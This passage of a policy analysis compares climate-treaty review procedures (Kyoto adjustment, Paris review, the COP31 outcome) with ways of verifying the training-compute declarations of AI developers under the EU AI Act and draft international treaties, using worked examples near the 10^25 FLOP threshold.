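The Convention's body for scientific advice must review the Katowice rules by 2028. C2ES points out that, without further instructions, the effective deadline is the climate conference at the end of that year. It proposed that governments set a start date and milestones at the Antalya conference in November 2026, to avoid arguing over highly technical rules in the last days before the deadline.

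The conference ended on 22 November, two days late, without adopting its main political decision, the "Antalya pact". The EU had insisted that the text refer to moving away from fossil fuels, and Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU's tactics for the failure. Their article appeared in the newsletter of the Third World Network, which generally sides with developing countries. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the UK and several climate-vulnerable nations also rejected the pact. The draft paragraphs welcoming the 140 reports and urging the remaining countries to file were lost with the pact, but this does not change any country's duties.

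Governments did agree on 36 agenda items, including guidance on the Article 6 markets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. A start date for the revision does not appear to have been among the notable results. Carbon Brief's long account has sections on Article 6, national targets and reform of the conferences, but none on the transparency rules.

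At Antalya, governments could not agree on guidance about the features national targets should have, and postponed the decision to the next conference, in Addis Ababa in November 2027. The delay will make the reviewers' work harder, because as long as countries can write vague conditions into their targets, reviewers will keep asking what the conditions are.

If the work begins in 2027, governments will have little evidence to draw on. The third reports are due at the end of 2028, after that year's conference, so governments will have only the reviews of the first round and part of the second. They will know which paragraphs confuse reviewers but much less about whether countries act on recommendations, which they would need to know to decide if advice without correction is enough.

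C2ES wants a narrow revision that clears up ambiguities, brings in what governments have decided since 2018 and leaves old political disputes alone. It worries that a quarrel could damage a part of the climate talks that has stayed technical and productive. A narrow revision is probably all that can pass, because climate conferences decide by consensus and any large emitter could block a stricter review. But governments would then not discuss changes such as letting the committee act without a country's consent. If they cannot agree by 2028, the 2018 rules will remain in force.

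## What this history implies for reviewing AI training compute

Some AI developers now have to declare their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while a model learns from its data. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training some of the largest models has taken more than 10^25 FLOPs. Developers calculate the figure themselves, as governments calculate their emissions, and outsiders usually see only the result. As in climate policy, a regulator or treaty body that doubts the figure can comment on it, publish a finding of error, or replace it with its own.

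### Why rules set lines by compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a practical reason for using training compute as a measure. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of training data, so one number captures both, and a developer can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission still calls it an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

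Researchers who draft treaties would mostly prefer to limit dangerous abilities directly. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas anyone who plans a training run can estimate its compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also settles for compute thresholds. An ideal agreement might approve each project based on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, but the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough for that.

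Training compute also becomes a less accurate proxy for capability over time, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same number of operations each year. A tonne of carbon dioxide, by contrast, warms the climate by the same amount whoever emits it. The Commission can therefore change the EU's threshold by delegated act, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes a procedure for changing its limits.

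### The EU's line at 10^25 FLOP

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having "high-impact capabilities", and so as posing systemic risk, unless its provider (normally the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market) can show otherwise. The provider of a model that poses systemic risk must test it for weaknesses, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

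The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will. Because companies book their chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. They report it to two significant figures and explain how they got it. The guidelines describe two methods:

- **From the hardware:** number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of each chip × average utilisation. Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually achieve.
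- **From the model's design:** for some large language models, about 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable values inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The Commission's example has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The hardware method closely resembles the multiplication used in an emissions inventory. Chips and seconds correspond to the activity data, and speed times utilisation corresponds to the emission factor. Utilisation is probably the easiest input to get wrong, because the other three appear on invoices and data sheets.

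As with emissions, part of a model's compute total depends on convention, so two honest companies that read the rules differently could end up on opposite sides of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Developers must count the compute they spend on generating private synthetic data, including the samples they discard. They may leave out tests that don't improve the model, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model imitates. Suppose a company spends 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP on its main run and 10^24 on generating synthetic data, and keeps one sample in ten. If it counted only the samples it kept, it would declare 9.5 × 10^24 and stay under the threshold, but the guidelines require it to declare 1.04 × 10^25, which is over.

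The Commission accepts any method that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported estimate. A company that declares 9.5 × 10^24 could therefore have used 1.2 × 10^25 without breaching the tolerance. The allowance makes sense for forecasts made before training, but it is much wider than the 0.4 per cent margin by which the Netherlands met its Kyoto limit.

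Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require a company to reduce risks or recall a model, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also act when a compute figure is disputed. If a company fails to notify the Commission of a model that meets the condition, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the company. It can also designate a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP if it judges the model's abilities or impact to be equivalent. A company whose model is designated on that basis may ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons. A company that notifies the Commission of a model but argues that it poses no systemic risk has a right to be heard before the Commission rejects its arguments, but its duties continue in the meantime.

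Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Commission's first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some asked about safety, security and outside testing. Others went to more than 30 companies and asked about copyright and summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. On these accounts, the Commission has not yet used its new powers to dispute a compute estimate, but etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it is building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on companies' own statements. This goes further than the Paris system, where reviewers work from what the government sends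 them.

### Draft treaties with inspectors on site

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. They published a complete draft treaty with far lower limits than the EU's.

| Compute used in training | What the draft treaty requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Nothing |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | A report before training starts, with the code, the data and a FLOP estimate; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
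| Over 10^24, or over 10^23 for further training of an existing model | A ban, apart from exemptions for purposes such as medical technology |

A Coalition Technical Body would run the system under an Executive Council. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the body's decisions. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would register these chips within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days.

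The draft handles doubtful declarations mainly by requiring approval before a training run. The technical body can refuse a run if the government does not give it enough access to the training data. Unauthorised development beyond the limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. Kyoto's presumption against countries that withheld data was a milder version of this. Scher and colleagues model their draft on arms control and do not cite Kyoto for this presumption, so the resemblance is not evidence that Kyoto influenced it.

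The EU and the draft treaty even measure compute in different units. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. The draft uses either that count or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. On a natural reading, a run in 32-bit arithmetic would score about twice as high under the treaty as under the EU's method. Governments avoided this sort of mismatch in emissions reporting by agreeing on the IPCC's methods, but AI has no body with the same standing.

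*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, focuses on the evidence that verifiers would need. For declared uses of compute, they would need to confirm that a model came from the run its developer described, and for undeclared uses, they would need to show that no secret run or data centre exists. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checking. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Others use devices, including equipment that monitors chips from the outside.

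*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, including these two. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors. Four, including one by Harack and colleagues, would have an authority approve large runs in advance, and three would have verifiers rerun parts of a declared workload to check whether the results match. The comparison has no category for a power to replace a declared figure. This is weak evidence that nobody wants such a power, because the comparison covers technical measures and leaves out the institutions that would settle disputes. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists the powers of an international AI institution, and how it should handle violations, as questions for future work.

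Hidden chips are a worrying problem for anyone reviewing AI training compute. Epoch AI, a research group, located the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden data centre is like a landfill missing from a national emissions inventory. Kyoto reviewers could estimate emissions from a missing landfill, but a verifier who does not know that a data centre exists has nothing to estimate from.

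Known chips are easier to check than most emissions. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so sales records provide a second count that does not come from the developer. Climate reviewers could often check an inventory only against the government's own statistics in another form.

### Climate policy as a model for AI

A few writers on AI governance look to the climate treaties. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists the 1992 Convention, Kyoto and Paris among its models from other fields. It concludes from them that policy should rest on scientific assessment and that rules should be updated as knowledge changes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents climate governance as both a model and a warning. It argues that AI and climate change both set immediate economic interests against long-term collective safety, and that cooperation on AI safety research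 could follow the example of climate science. But it adds that AI moves faster, involves more varied actors and affects competition more immediately.

Neither argument is about who may correct a declared number, so the conclusions below are inferences from the climate record. No AI treaty has tested them.

### A declaration just under the line

Suppose a company rents 5,000 H100 chips for 50 days. Each has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. The company says the chips ran at 44.5 per cent of peak on average, but it has lost the logs that would prove this. At that rate, the total is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 5 per cent below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

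A Paris-style team would recommend that the company document its utilisation figure. The declaration would stay at 9.5 × 10^24 with the recommendation attached, and the company would have no extra duties.

Now suppose the reviewers had Kyoto's power. They recalculate from the model's parameters and training tokens, arrive at the same 9.5 × 10^24, and judge that figure uncertain by 40 per cent. Kyoto's multiplier for that degree of uncertainty was 1.12:

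9.5 × 10^24 × 1.12 = 1.06 × 10^25

The corrected figure is above the threshold. The calculation only illustrates the mechanism, because Kyoto's multipliers were made for emissions and nobody has shown that errors in compute estimates follow the same pattern. An uncertainty of 40 per cent would also exceed the Commission's 30 per cent tolerance, and is more plausible for a forecast or an outsider's estimate than for a finished run with complete logs.

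At 30 per cent uncertainty, the Kyoto multiplier would be 1.06 and the result 1.007 × 10^25, just over the threshold. At 10 per cent, the multiplier would be 1.02 and the result 9.7 × 10^24, which is under it. A company close to the threshold would therefore have a strong reason to keep its logs, much as Kyoto's margin gave governments a reason to compile proper inventories. If the reviewers instead assumed 50 per cent utilisation, as the Commission does in its own worked examples, the total would be 1.07 × 10^25, over the threshold without any multiplier. The default utilisation rate would matter as much as the multiplier, so the rules would have to fix it in advance.

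A correction margin would also have a different effect on compute than it had on emissions. An emissions account is a running total, so a 12 per cent margin on cattle methane took some units from a country and left the rest of its account alone. A compute threshold only separates runs above it from runs below it. If the threshold is 10^25, the same margin would change nothing for a company that declares 5 × 10^24, but it would put a company that declares 9.5 × 10^24 over the threshold. If errors did follow the distribution behind Kyoto's multipliers, the chance that this second run really exceeded 10^25 would be only about 38 per cent.

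That may still be the right choice if missing a dangerous model is much worse than regulating a harmless one. But the case for it has to rest on the harm each mistake would do, not on accuracy. Kyoto's negotiators could largely avoid arguing about which mistake was worse because a modest error in either direction cost a modest sum.

### Three designs for review

Under a comment-only design, experts question declarations and publish advice. If the design allows correction with appeal, they can replace a declared figure, and the declarant can take the dispute to a separate body. A mixed design would have experts comment on every declaration but replace a figure only in narrow cases. For example, they might do so only if the declared total is within 30 per cent of the threshold and the declarant has either withheld its records or left out compute that the rules plainly include.

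| | Comment only | Correction with appeal | Comment first, correction in narrow cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest climate precedent | Paris review | Kyoto adjustment | EU technical corrections, with their initial checks and minimum size |
| Result for the company at 9.5 × 10^24 | Figure stands | 1.06 × 10^25, unless the appeal succeeds | Figure stands if the company finds its logs; otherwise experts may correct it |
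| Sovereignty | Easiest for states to accept | Hardest | Acceptable, perhaps, if governments agree the cases in advance |
| Trade secrets | Declarant decides what to show | Experts need records, or a presumption against those who refuse | Experts need detailed records only near the line |
| Unequal capacity | Lenient towards poor records | Severe towards poor records | Severe only where poor records could change the answer |
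| Speed | Advice may arrive after the run | Appeals may outlast the run | Fast only if checks start before the run |

Sovereignty is less of an obstacle when a government checks companies than when an international body checks a state, or a company that a state protects. The EU applies its rules to foreign firms that sell models in Europe, and a firm that objects can stay out of that market. In the climate case, governments accepted correction where they had binding limits and got something in return, such as the right to trade emission units or a place in the EU. States would probably accept correction of their compute figures only as part of a bargain with binding limits and a reward, perhaps access to advanced chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues contains such a bargain, since it would deny uncooperative states the chips.

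Their draft also shows that the effect of a review depends on what happens when the two sides disagree. Under Paris the government's figure stands, while under Kyoto a disputed correction waited for a ruling. In the draft, disagreement stops a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, because the run can't start until both the American and the Chinese inspectors have signed. But the vetoes on the Executive Council weaken the review by letting either country block a decision of the technical body that went against it. Correction by the body's experts would therefore be weakest against the two countries where most of the leading developers are.

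**Trade secrets** are a bigger obstacle to reviewing compute than to reviewing emissions from cement or cattle. The number of parameters and training tokens can reveal a good deal about how a company builds its models. The hardware method needs only the number of chips, the dates and the utilisation logs. Reviewers could check most totals from these records and ask about the model's design only if the records were inconclusive. Scher and colleagues would go much further, giving the technical body supervised access to all code and training data, though inspectors could not take data or storage devices away.

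A secrecy promise like the one Kyoto's experts made would reassure an AI company less if the expert came from a rival's home government or hoped to work for a competitor later. Permanent staff, which New Zealand once suggested for the climate reviews, would suit AI reviews better than borrowed specialists. That is also an inference, and permanent staff would need steady funding.

**Unequal capacity** takes a different form in AI. Many poor countries lack the money to measure their own herds, but a company that can pay for 10^25 FLOP can afford to log its chips. Smaller firms that modify someone else's model, however, may honestly not know how much compute was used to train it. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a firm generally becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the firm can't find out or estimate that compute for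 a model with systemic risk, the cutoff is instead a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A published default like this is fairer to a badly informed firm than a penalty margin.

Reviewers may be the ones short of capacity, as they were under Kyoto and Paris. It helps that there are far fewer large AI developers than countries, and that a threshold lets reviewers ignore most doubts about declared figures. With Kyoto's 1.12 multiplier, no declared figure below 8.9 × 10^24 could cross a threshold of 10^25, so a small office could spend its time on the few declarations just under the threshold and on looking for missing ones.

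The biggest problem with applying the climate procedures to AI training is that they are slow. The run in the example lasted 50 days, so the same chips could finish six more like it during a 47-week Kyoto review, and 14 in the two years between Paris reports. Emissions accounting could tolerate delay because a country could hand over the missing units later. A company can't undo a training run, and it can't retrieve the copies of a model once it has published the parameters. Any useful check therefore has to begin with the forecast, as the Commission and Scher and colleagues both propose, and continue during the run.

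For a regulator with authority over companies, the mixed design seems the best of the three. It keeps correction for cases where a company can avoid it by producing its records, and it exempts companies far from the threshold. But with any margin near a threshold, companies would have reason to aim just below the margin. Regulators would also need to define in numbers the narrow cases where correction applies, which governments have yet to do for the "significant and persistent" faults that the Paris committee may take up.

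In a treaty between states without binding limits, governments would probably let expert reviewers only comment on declared figures, not correct them. This would be more useful than Paris review if the experts had to publish their own estimate beside the declared one. The company's 9.5 × 10^24 would remain the official figure, but anyone could see the reviewers' estimate of 1.07 × 10^25.

### Outside inspection at the end of 2026

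Only the EU example above involves a regulator that can already overrule a developer. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This power covers models on the European market. A treaty would have to cover the harder case of a model that a company or an army trains abroad and keeps entirely out of Europe.

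In the United States, the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives no outside expert the power to overrule a company's figures. The same month, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

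Neither plan involves declaring training compute or admitting inspectors. Even the reports and consultations that China accepted at Copenhagen went further, because they gave other countries declared figures to question, and the AI dialogue has none. The climate history suggests that, as a next step, countries would more readily agree to declare compute, perhaps in a register of large chip clusters and planned runs, than to let others correct their declarations. Developing countries took 14 years to move from the gentle review agreed at Cancún to the common Paris rules, and AI developers can train several generations of models in that time.
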